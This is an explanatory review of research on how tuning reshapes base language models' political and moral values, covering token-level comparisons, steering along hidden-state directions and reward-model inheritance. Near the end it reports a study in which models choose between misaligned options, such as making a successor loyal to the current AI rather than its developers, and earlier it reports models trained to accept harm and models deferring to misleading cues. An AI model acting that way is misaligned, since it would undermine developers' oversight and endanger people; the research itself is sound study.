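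If the theory is right, training a model on one opinion should also shift its other opinions towards those of people who hold the first. The findings so far are mixed. In OLMo 3, many safety-related values rose and fell together during tuning, as predicted. But the models that Liu and colleagues trained on survey answers mostly learned to choose certain option numbers. A character with political convictions would not choose answers by their number, so at least some tuning changes measured opinions without selecting a character.

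A direct test would compare two small training sets of equal size, one with a combination of opinions that is common in the pretraining text and one with a combination that hardly anyone holds. If tuning selects a character, the model should learn the common combination from fewer examples and generalize it further to topics outside the training set. Equal results would count against this theory, because the model would then be learning each opinion separately.

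## Comparing base and tuned models token by token

Before designing the URIAL prompt, Lin and colleagues compared base and tuned models one token at a time. The two kinds of model usually agreed on the next token, which supports the superficial alignment hypothesis for knowledge and style. However, this comparison could easily miss a change in opinion, because a model can reverse its position on an issue by changing a single word.

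### Ranking the tuned model's words

The tuned model first answers a question by greedy decoding, always choosing its most probable token. For each position in this answer, the base model receives the question and the tokens before that position, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The researchers rank these tokens from most to least probable and look up the one that the tuned model wrote. They call the position unshifted if that token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

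In 1,000 answers from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 77.7% of the tokens were the ones the base model ranked first, and 92.2% were in its top three. Lin and colleagues also compared Llama 2 with Vicuna, which was made from it by SFT, and Mistral 7B with Mistral-Instruct. They report that 5% to 7% of tokens shifted, or fell outside the base model's top three, across the three pairs. This is slightly less than the 7.8% implied by their top-three figure for Llama 2 and its chat version.

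The shifted tokens were mostly words that set a tone or organise an answer, such as "Thank", "Hello" and "Here", or that belong to warnings and refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Factual words were mostly unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and details of the dog's size. The models differed most at the start of an answer. As the answer went on, the KL divergence between them fell, and the base model's probability for the tuned model's tokens rose towards 1.

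The questions were the same 1,000 instructions that Lin and colleagues used to test URIAL, not questions from opinion surveys. On a political question, some words that look stylistic would affect the stance. According to *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a base model answered political prompts in a partisan voice, sometimes left-leaning and sometimes right-leaning, while its tuned version began by acknowledging that the issue was complex. Starting with "However" or "It's important to" can be enough to turn a partisan answer into a neutral one.

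### Reading an answer that already takes a side

In this procedure, the base model predicts each token of the tuned model's answer and never writes its own. Suppose the tuned model writes, "Countries should admit more immigrants, because". Given these words, the base model will predict an argument for immigration, perhaps about jobs that employers can't fill. If the sentence had contained "fewer" instead of "more", it would have predicted an argument against. When its predictions match the rest of the paragraph, this shows that it can predict how such arguments go, not that it would have argued for that side in an answer of its own.

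Suppose also that the answer has 100 tokens, and that the base model gives "more" a probability of only 0.02 but ranks each of the other 99 tokens first. The comparison would then show 99% agreement, even though the base model would produce "more" in only about one of every 50 samples at that position.

Text also tends to become more predictable as a model writes it. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this in *LLM Probability Concentration* using the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor usually fell over the course of an answer. Replacing the preceding text with random tokens made it jump, but it fell again as the model continued from its own words. Some of the agreement that Lin and colleagues found late in answers may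 therefore come from this general narrowing, rather than from tuning leaving the later content unchanged.

Tuning cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. This matters for opinions because a model often takes a side in the first few words of its answer. But the branching factor counts different wordings as different choices, even if they express the same opinion. A model that opens with "Yes", "Certainly" or "I agree" equally often would be counted as having three choices, even if it always supports the policy in question.

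### A reversal that doesn't count as a shift

Suppose a base model and its tuned version must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether their country should admit more immigrants. The base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.55, while the tuned model gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The tuned model writes "Yes", which is the base model's second most probable answer, so the position is marginal and doesn't count as shifted. But the more probable answer has changed from "No" to "Yes", and in 100 samples we would expect about 95 "Yes" answers instead of 45.

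The KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model does register the change:

0.95 · ln(0.95/0.45) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.55) ≈ 0.71 − 0.12 = 0.59 nats

If "Yes" begins a 100-token answer and the two models assign identical probabilities to every token after it, the average divergence is about 0.006 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of information when the logarithm is natural.) Averaging over the whole answer would therefore make the reversal look negligible.

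Ranks can also exaggerate a difference. If the base model would have started with "Yes" and the tuned model starts with "Absolutely", the position may count as shifted even though both answers express the same opinion.

Large changes at a single answer position occur in real models. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares how 15 pairs of base and tuned models choose a number from 30 options. It calculates the full distribution of answers instead of estimating it from samples. In all 15 pairs, the tuned model's choices were less evenly spread. One base model's most likely answer was 17, with a probability of 0.178, while its tuned version chose 15 with a probability of 0.993. The paper also reports that the base model's weights didn't predict which number would be most likely after tuning. This is a reason not to assume that tuning always strengthens the base model's preferred answer, although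 the test involved numbers rather than opinions.

### How much a few tokens can carry

Changing a small share of tokens can have a large effect on the result. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The two models' probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. Yet inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions recovered the gain in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions removed it.

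SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which applies Lin and colleagues' rank classes to mathematics and reasoning, also found larger shifts after SFT. The share of shifted tokens therefore depends on the training method, but a low share doesn't mean the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

Two models can agree on nearly every token in ordinary answers and still make very different choices when safety is at stake. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people and the other to avoid it. When either version answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, the other would have chosen a different token at only about 2% of positions. But in a separate test, where the model had to choose between an operational goal and people's safety,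 the version trained to accept risk avoided harm in 25% of cases, compared with 56% for the version trained to avoid it.

The researchers then trained smaller models on the correct answers from each version. For one smaller model, the choice of answers made a difference of 23 percentage points in how often it avoided harm, and for the other, 28 points. Leaving the diverging tokens out of training reduced these gaps by 59% and 29% respectively, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen other tokens did not reduce them consistently. Many of the diverging tokens were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather", which a researcher looking for opinions would probably ignore.

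*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a similar concentration when it compared response probabilities under neutral prompts with those under prompts that encouraged a trait. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total absolute difference for a preference for owls, and 71% for malicious responses. These results come from differently trained or differently prompted models, not from ordinary base and tuned pairs. Even so, they suggest that a small number of shifted tokens is weak evidence that a model's values have stayed the same.

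### Nudging a base model where it is unsure

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, found that a base model's uncertainty helps predict where its tuned version will disagree. On school mathematics problems, when Llama 2 70B gave its most probable token less than a 10% chance, it disagreed with its chat version more than 90% of the time. Positions where the top probability was below 50% made up only 11% of the total, but included over 80% of the positions that Lin and colleagues would call shifted.

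This suggested a way to make an assistant without tuning the large model. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, then a small tuned model supplies one word before the base model continues. Across 11 benchmarks, the base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 33.8% on its own and 57.9% with help from the 7B chat model, compared with 56.7% for the 70B chat model. The small model typically supplied about a tenth of the tokens.

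Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3. Most of the nudges came early in the answer, after which the base model's branching factor fell. They take this as evidence that tuning steers a model onto predictable paths it had already learned. That is plausible, but like the URIAL results, it doesn't explain why an assistant takes one side of an issue rather than the other.

Fei and colleagues say in a footnote that by "alignment" they mainly mean following instructions, not conforming to human values. The distinction would matter in the invented immigration case. The base model gives "No" a probability of 0.55, which is above the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 used in their main experiments, so the small model wouldn't intervene. With greedy decoding, the nudged model would answer "No", while the tuned model would answer "Yes". The nudged model could therefore write like an assistant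 but still give the base model's opinion.

On another question, the base model might be unsure how to begin, and the small assistant's first word could decide which position the answer takes. A nudged model's value profile might then combine the opinions of two models, depending on where the base model was confident. The base model's confidence is also an imperfect guide to what training will change. In *Sparse but Critical*, the less restricted training method also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions.

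### Changing only the final layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of a tuned model's behaviour they could reproduce by changing only the last step of the base model's calculation. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h. A final matrix W then converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers kept h as the base model computed it and added a correction to the matrix:

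scores = (W + ΔW) · h

The researchers trained a correction, ΔW, to make the base model's next-token probabilities match the chat model's. ΔW can change which words the model outputs, but not how the earlier layers process the text. They call what it captures "superficial knowledge."

With the correction, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 stopped giving unsafe or toxic answers in the tests, as their chat versions had. On average, they also gained 78% of the chat models' improvement in truthfulness and 58% of their improvement in school mathematics. In one problem about the cost of pastries, the corrected model set out its working much as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

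The correction removed nearly all of the large difference between the base and chat models' probabilities over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer. Later in the answer, the original difference was smaller, but the correction removed less of it. Small differences late in an answer may therefore involve more than style, which is easy to miss when only counting shifted tokens.

A "superficial" change can still be large, and the term doesn't imply that the base model was cautious by default. The final matrix in Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights, and the correction had to be learned from the chat model. The safety result suggests that h already contained much of the information needed to decide when to refuse, and that some of the distinctions behind the chat model's caution were therefore latent in the base model's representation. A correction that made the model refuse everything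 would also have passed the safety tests, but the corrected models solved mathematics problems too, so they could at least distinguish these problems from harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues didn't test opinions, though their method would be suitable for doing so. Changing the final matrix could easily make "Yes" more likely on every question. But for the corrected model to support immigration and oppose the death penalty, h would have to differ between the two issues in a way the final matrix could use. If the corrected model matched the tuned model's positions across many issues, the base model's earlier layers must already have supplied the necessary distinctions. A poor match would suggest that tuning had changed something in those layers.

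### Probabilities at the answer itself

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* contains the closest existing test on political questions. Asking the base models directly didn't work, because "yes" and "no" were usually not among their ten most probable next tokens. The researchers therefore began each prompt with 60 political questions and one Swiss politician's answers, then asked the model to predict that politician's answer to another question. They repeated this for 192 members of parliament, averaged the probability of "yes", and compared it with the share of members who had answered yes.

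One statement was that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. About 30% of the politicians agreed. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave "yes" an average probability of about 51%, while the tuned version gave it about 3%. As in the invented case, "no" was probably the base model's second choice for many of the politicians, so the rank classes would have missed much of the reversal. The reversal also doesn't show in the average size of the models' errors over the seven statements tested, which was 9.2 percentage points before tuning and 9.4 after.

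Most of the other changes in the Llama models were smaller, and the researchers found no consistent liberal or conservative lean in them. A model's prediction about a politician is also not quite the same as its own opinion. Tuning raised the 70B model's accuracy at predicting individual answers from 54.5% to 83.9%, so part of the change may reflect better prediction. On the parenting statement, however, the tuned model underestimated by more than the base model had overestimated.

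*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares base and tuned models by their probabilities for numbered options, averaged over both orders. Scores for benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on the questionnaire scale. Across all ten values, though, changes on the questionnaire didn't consistently match changes on the paper's other measure. So probabilities at the right position can reveal a change that rank classes would miss, but they don't show how the model will behave elsewhere.

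### A measurement that fits the question

A fairer token-level comparison would give both models the same text, written by neither, that ends just before a position is stated. The text could be a question followed by "My answer is". The researcher would add up the probabilities of the different ways of expressing each position, then compare the two models' log-odds of support over opposition. In the invented case, the log-odds rise from −0.2 to 2.9. Repeating the test with the statement reversed would help separate an opinion from a habit of saying yes.

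For longer answers, researchers could adapt a method from *Features as Rewards* (2026), a study of factual accuracy. It marks the names and other entities in both the base model's and the trained model's responses, then calculates the KL divergence separately for those that are supported by evidence and those that aren't. To study opinions, a researcher could instead mark the phrases that state or qualify a position. Including the base model's responses would show whether the tuned model had nearly ruled out positions that the base model often took.

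Replacing the first token of a tuned model's answer could show how much the rest of the answer depends on it. For example, a researcher could make the model begin with "No" where it would normally write "Yes". If the model then defended "No", rather than adding "but" and returning to its usual position, that one word would have determined the stance of the whole answer.

The other option is to let each model write complete answers on its own and compare the stances of those answers, as Bhatia and colleagues did. This catches changes that a comparison at a single token position would miss, because an answer that begins with "Yes" can still end up neutral.

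*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) also collected political answers from base and tuned models separately. After tuning, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen2.5 14B. The paper also measured how consistent each model's stances were. Tuning made Qwen more consistent when it took a side, with agreement rising from 63.0% to 70.3% when neutral and unsure answers were excluded. When those answers were included, agreement fell from 56.5% to 54.2%.

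## Political and moral directions inside the network

The correction that Chen and colleagues learned for Llama 2's final layer suggested that the base model already had much of the information needed to decide when to refuse. Other researchers have looked for political and moral distinctions in models' internal activity before and after tuning, and have found them in base models. But a model can distinguish Republican text from Democratic text without favouring either party.

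### How researchers find a direction and test it

Researchers call the list of numbers that each layer of a model computes for a token the hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the list is 4,096 numbers long. A direction is a list of 4,096 weights, one for each of those numbers. To score a text, researchers take a hidden state h, often that of the last token, multiply each number by its weight in the direction v, and add up the results:

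score = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

If Republican texts tend to score higher than Democratic ones, v is a partisan direction.

The simplest way to get the weights, called a difference of means, is to average the hidden states for each group of texts and subtract one average from the other. Another way is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the group from the hidden state, and use its weights as the direction. A probe often separates the groups better because it can discount numbers in the hidden state that vary for unrelated reasons, but it can also pick up incidental differences, such as hashtags that one party uses more.

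Unlike these two methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled texts. It is a separate network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state from a small number of them. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what it seems to represent.

Even if a direction separates two groups of texts perfectly, the model may not use it when writing. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state h while the model generates text. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction v, so that h becomes h + αv. In ablation, they remove the part of h that lies along v. If the text becomes more Republican when α is positive and more Democratic when it is negative, the later layers respond to the direction. A random direction of the same length is a useful control, since any large enough change to h will affect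 the output.

### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a partisan direction in the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When asked to name the author's party, the model was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a probe on the hidden states at layer 18. Given one tweet from each party, the probe would score the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a difference-of-means direction. If the probe's scores are normally distributed, a cut-off on them would classify roughly 83% of tweets correctly, so the hidden states contained more information about party than the model's answers did.

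Tam then steered the model on 150 political prompts. When steered towards the Democrats, it completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system. When steered towards the Republicans, it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed the words to a Republican congressman, in a quotation Tam could not trace. Asked for the best places in the US to move to, it suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle in the Democratic direction and Oklahoma City and Omaha in the Republican direction. Steering didn't always work. For example, the model argued against repealing Obamacare when steered in either direction. The paper gives examples but no success rate.

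In *The Neutral Mask*, also published in June 2026, Tam compared this model with its base version. She gave both models 84 unfinished sentences, some political ("Abortion access in America should be...") and some not ("The best way to cook a steak is..."), and scored the models' hidden states along the direction she had already found.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest partisan score | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |
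| Mean score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different autoencoder features active | 706 | 244 |

The tuned model's scores covered less than a quarter of the base model's range, and its text was more balanced. The base model completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative think tank's own voice, while the tuned model described the organisation from the outside. The base model also wrote that abortion access should be a right and that Medicare for All would be a disaster.

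Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to find five features with clear political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. Some of them were occasionally active in the base model on the 84 prompts, but none was active in the tuned model. She then steered both models along two of these features on 12 prompts. When steered along the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model described their aims neutrally. She concludes that tuning leaves the partisan structure in place but stops it from affecting the output.

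Tam's earlier experiment produced partisan text from the same tuned model by steering along the full direction, so "severs" is too strong. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that changing the output of selected attention heads, which are components within a layer, shifted the political leanings of tuned models in several languages. At the highest setting in *The Neutral Mask*, the two political features moved the partisan score by less than 1.5, compared with 12 for the full direction. Steering that changed the base model's text did not have the same effect on the tuned model, but stronger steering might have. The five features are also still present in the tuned model, since Tam originally found them in its activity as it processed the tweets.

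The evidence about the base model has gaps too. Tam trained the probe only on the tuned model, and she warns in a footnote that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship. Even a random direction would give each model a set of scores, so the table alone doesn't show that the two models share a partisan direction. The tuned model's mean score is about twice that of the average Republican tweet (0.080), even though its answers were neutral, so the scores also reflect things other than partisanship. One contributor is a feature for formal text with numbered points, a format more common in the Republican tweets.

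Steering the base model provides more direct evidence, though the published anti-Biden example is much clearer than the progressive one. When steered with the progressive feature, the model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", but it had begun the same way without steering.

Differences in prompt format may explain some of the compression. In the first study, the tuned model continued the unfinished sentences, completing one about Medicare for All with "a step back for patient care" even after Tam had removed the partisan direction. In the second study, it responded to similar sentences in the style of an assistant, which suggests that it received the prompts in chat format. If so, every prompt ended with the same chat marker, and hidden states taken at that marker would vary less regardless of how tuning had affected the model's politics.

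The paper's title and abstract differ between versions on whether to call this tuning RLHF. One version attributes the change to RLHF throughout, while a later one says that Llama 3.1's post-training used no reinforcement learning. Either way, the experiment can't show which stage of tuning caused the change, because it compares only the base model with the finished assistant. It also covers only one fairly small model and one kind of disagreement, between the two main US parties.

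### Moral foundations in seven pairs of models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

For each moral foundation, Yu and colleagues collected about 200 short scenarios. They defined the foundation's direction as the difference between the model's mean hidden state on these scenarios and its mean hidden state on breaches of ordinary social convention. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, all five directions separated the posts better than chance. They conclude that moral structure emerges during pretraining and that tuning selectively reorganizes it.

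The separation was often modest. The team reports only that every result exceeded 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it chose the best layer in each case. The directions may also capture subject matter. Posts about cruelty contain different words from posts about disloyalty, so a model could learn to separate them without any notion of right and wrong. The comparison with social conventions controls for the format of the scenarios but only partly for their subjects.

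Tuning had different effects in different model families. The team's measure of separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 in the base models. After tuning, it rose by 0.35 for care in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but fell by between 0.09 and 0.34 for all five moral foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama 3.1 70B, it changed by at most 0.14 on any foundation. These comparisons slightly favour the base models, because the team measured both versions at the layer where the base version did best.

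The two Llama models also became more consistent from layer to layer after tuning. In the base 8B model, the moral posts scored below the convention baseline at 33% of layers, the reverse of what the direction should produce. In the tuned version, this happened at 4% of layers. In the 70B model, the figure fell from 25% to 3%.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect output by steering the models during a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers changed roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. Tuning reduced the response per unit of steering by a factor of two to four in the Qwen models, but raised it from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral 7B. Steering also changed answers to a question about political ideology, in line with the known association between conservatism and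 concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Tuning made Llama 3.1 8B more responsive to moral directions on a questionnaire, but in Tam's study it made the same model less responsive to partisan features in free text. Both results could be correct, since only the questionnaire forced the model to take a position. Base models also tend to answer questionnaires poorly, which could make them look unresponsive. Still, the Llama and Mistral results are evidence against a general rule that tuning disconnects values from output.

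### Deference to a misleading cue

Tuning doesn't always build on a direction that the base model already had. As described earlier, Gupta and colleagues found that most base models rarely changed a correct answer because of a misleading cue, and that their internal activity only faintly indicated which cues would sway the tuned versions.

The team also computed a direction for each kind of cue from the difference between cases where the tuned model gave in and cases where it resisted. These directions worked on datasets not used to compute them, with average scores of 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model. Subtracting them restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where a model had given in, compared with under 5% for subtracting a random direction.

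Gupta and colleagues then computed the corresponding directions in the base models and compared the two sets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was between 0.04 and 0.10 in four of the five families, or an angle of 84 to 88 degrees, and 0.19 in Qwen2.5, whose base model already gave in often. They conclude that tuning strengthens a weak signal three- to fivefold and turns it into a new, coherent direction.

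The low cosine rules out the possibility that these four base models had a strong version of the tuned model's direction that went unused on these prompts. It doesn't prove that tuning created the disposition from nothing. When two groups of hidden states barely differ, the difference between their averages is mostly noise, and noise is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction. The base models also received the same prompts as the tuned ones, probably including chat markers they had not learned to use.

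In checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, the change appeared after SFT. Among questions the model could answer correctly without the cue, the share on which it followed the cue rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. The directions after SFT had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with those in the final model, so the later stages mostly kept what SFT had produced. This fits the large effect of SFT on stances in other models, though the evidence comes from a single series of checkpoints.

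*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the direction separating true statements from false ones was very similar in the base and tuned versions of the same models, and that steering with one version's direction worked in the other. The refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, differed between versions. The tuned version's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's had little effect in the tuned one.

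One possible explanation is that pretraining produces directions for properties of text, such as whether a statement is true or which party its author belongs to, because these help to predict the next word. Refusing and deferring are things an assistant does in reply to a user, so pretraining is less likely to produce directions for them. This explanation fits most of these results, but Qwen2.5 is an exception, and Du and colleagues cite earlier work that found usable refusal directions in base models too.

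### From a direction to a value

A language model needs to represent partisanship to predict partisan text. When a tweet begins "The Biden administration's", the next words depend heavily on the author's party, so a model that tracks the party will predict them better. It needs to do this equally well for both parties. A direction that separates them has a Republican end and a Democratic end, and its existence doesn't show which end the model is closer to by default. Finding one in a base model therefore doesn't show that the base model already had the tuned model's political values.

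A simplified calculation separates the questions. Let s be the score of a text along the partisan direction, positive for Republican text, and suppose that the log-odds of the model supporting tighter limits on immigration are

log-odds of support = a + b · s

Here b is how strongly the direction affects the answer, and a is the model's lean when the text gives no sign of party. A hypothetical base model with a = 0 and b = 2 supports tighter limits 88% of the time after Republican text (s = 1), 12% of the time after Democratic text (s = −1), and 50% of the time after neutral text. If tuning changes only a, to −2, support after neutral text falls to 12%. The tuned model then has a lean that the base model lacked, even though the direction is the same in both.

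A probe finds the direction used to compute s but doesn't measure a or b. Steering gives some information about b. The results for Qwen, Llama and Mistral suggest that tuning can raise or lower b, and the low cosines for deference suggest that it can also change the direction. To learn about a, researchers have to see which side the model takes when the prompt favours neither.

Successful steering also doesn't show that a model normally relies on a direction. The tuned model's refusal direction can make a base model refuse, even though a base model rarely refuses by default. In the terms used earlier, this suggests that refusal is latent in representation but not latent by default. It may show only that the base model's later layers can turn the signal into a refusal.

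*The Assistant Axis* found that the main directions distinguishing one character from another were nearly identical in the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B. The researchers had the tuned version play hundreds of characters, then ran the base version on its answers. The directions persisted, but a direction's role can change with tuning. In base models, steering towards the Assistant end of the axis mainly produced helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches. Tuning made the model speak as an AI assistant unless told otherwise.

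A stronger test of inherited political values would train separate partisan probes on the base and tuned models, using the same texts in the same format. Researchers could then check whether each probe works on the other model and how much the same push along the partisan direction changes each model's answers. They would still need to ask both models questions in original and reversed wordings, as Ceron and colleagues did with the base version of OLMo 3. The stances found in that study are better evidence of a lean before tuning than a partisan direction would be, because they show which side the model's answers favored.

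## Which pretraining differences survive tuning

A tuned model's values may not come from pretraining, even if the base model's answers already lean toward them. Researchers can test this more directly by tuning two different base models in the same way. If the tuned models still differ, the cause must be a difference that existed before tuning. Bhatia and colleagues studied only the tuning stages and left this question to later work. Other teams have since compared models from different companies or deliberately changed the pretraining text.

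### Reward models that prefer "freedom" or "love"

Christian and colleagues compared reward models built on Llama with reward models built on Gemma. They started from an earlier observation about two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest to "Freedom".

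To see how general this was, the team took ten leading reward models and wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Each model scored words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of concern. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", relate to individual goals, while communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", relate to other people. When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were of medium size, with averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

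The Llama-based models favor agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens in the whole vocabulary included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

The reversal matters because a reward model might score a word highly whatever the question. Some of the team's results for a second dictionary, which covers the five moral foundations, fail this check. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based ones did, both as answers for the best thing and as answers for the worst, so this difference probably isn't a moral preference. Only words about care showed the expected reversal.

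The team then looked at the language models themselves, using the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the first dictionary. The split between agency and communion appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so it existed before tuning.

### Treating the difference between two models as a reward

Christian and colleagues used the formula for preference optimisation in reverse, to find the reward that would turn one model into another:

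r(y) = β · log[p₂(y)/p₁(y)] + a constant

This works for almost any two models, even if nobody trained the second from the first. The team could therefore ask which answers training would have to reward to turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw ratio is misleading for words that neither model would ever use. Suppose one model gives a junk token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a million. The difference in logarithms is 13.8, although nobody would notice it in the models' answers. The team therefore weighted the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

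score = ½ · (p₁ + p₂) · (log p₂ − log p₁)

The junk token now scores about 0.000007. An answer whose probability rises from 10% to 60% scores 0.63, even though the logarithm of that probability rises by only 1.8. As a check, the team fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and those ten words scored highest.

For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens, and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. The team repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size, so the split isn't limited to small models. But these were instruction-tuned versions answering a single question, and some of the gap may come from Meta's and Google's tuning.

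### How much preference data closes the gap

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same data and settings for both. They used two preference datasets that don't overlap: all of Skywork's roughly 77,000 comparisons, and sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 from the about 850,000 in Unified Feedback. Each run went through its data twice. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and had each checkpoint score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever.

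In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over the first four checkpoints as the models moved towards each other, then stayed about the same for the rest of the 9,578 steps. During those checkpoints, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

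The amount of data mattered, but the choice of dataset made little difference. The team estimates that offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. This estimate doesn't hold for every base model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based model after 106,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

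These runs show that a reward model keeps some of the values of the model it starts from. They are weaker evidence about pretraining alone, because developers had already tuned both starting models. The runs also used LoRA, and training all of the model's weights might have removed more of the difference.

### Two routes into the tuned model

If reward models inherit values, pretraining can influence an assistant in two ways. It shapes the starting model's log-odds between two answers. If the developer builds the reward model from a similar base model, pretraining also shapes the difference in reward between those answers, which is divided by β and added to the log-odds.

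Suppose a starting model slightly prefers "freedom" to "love", with log-odds of 0.5, or a probability of 62%. If the reward model has inherited a preference for "freedom" and scores it 0.1 higher, then with β at 0.1 the log-odds rise to 1.5 and the probability to 82%. Halving β lets the tuned model move further from the starting model, but it also doubles the effect of the reward, so the probability rises to 92%. A developer therefore can't remove a base model's preference by lowering β if the reward model shares that preference.

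Building the reward model from another model family might offset the lean, but it would bring in that family's values. With DPO, language models often write or judge the comparisons, so some inherited values could still get in. Christian and colleagues didn't tune language models with their reward models, so we don't know how much this second route adds to the opinions of a finished assistant.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

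Llama and Gemma differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what caused the split. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied only the training text about AI systems. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. For one model, they replaced most documents that discuss AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behave badly or well when the stakes are high.

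The test had 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the current system's goals. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, and the team held back the rest. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option.

| Pretraining text | Covered questions | Held-out questions |
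|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then received the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 comparisons. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time on the covered questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The gap was 36 percentage points before tuning and 25 after, so most of it remained.

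The documents about badly behaved AI made the base model 6 points worse than the unfiltered one, but after tuning it was the better of the two. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. A difference between two base models can reverse during tuning, so measuring a base model is not enough to predict the assistant's values.

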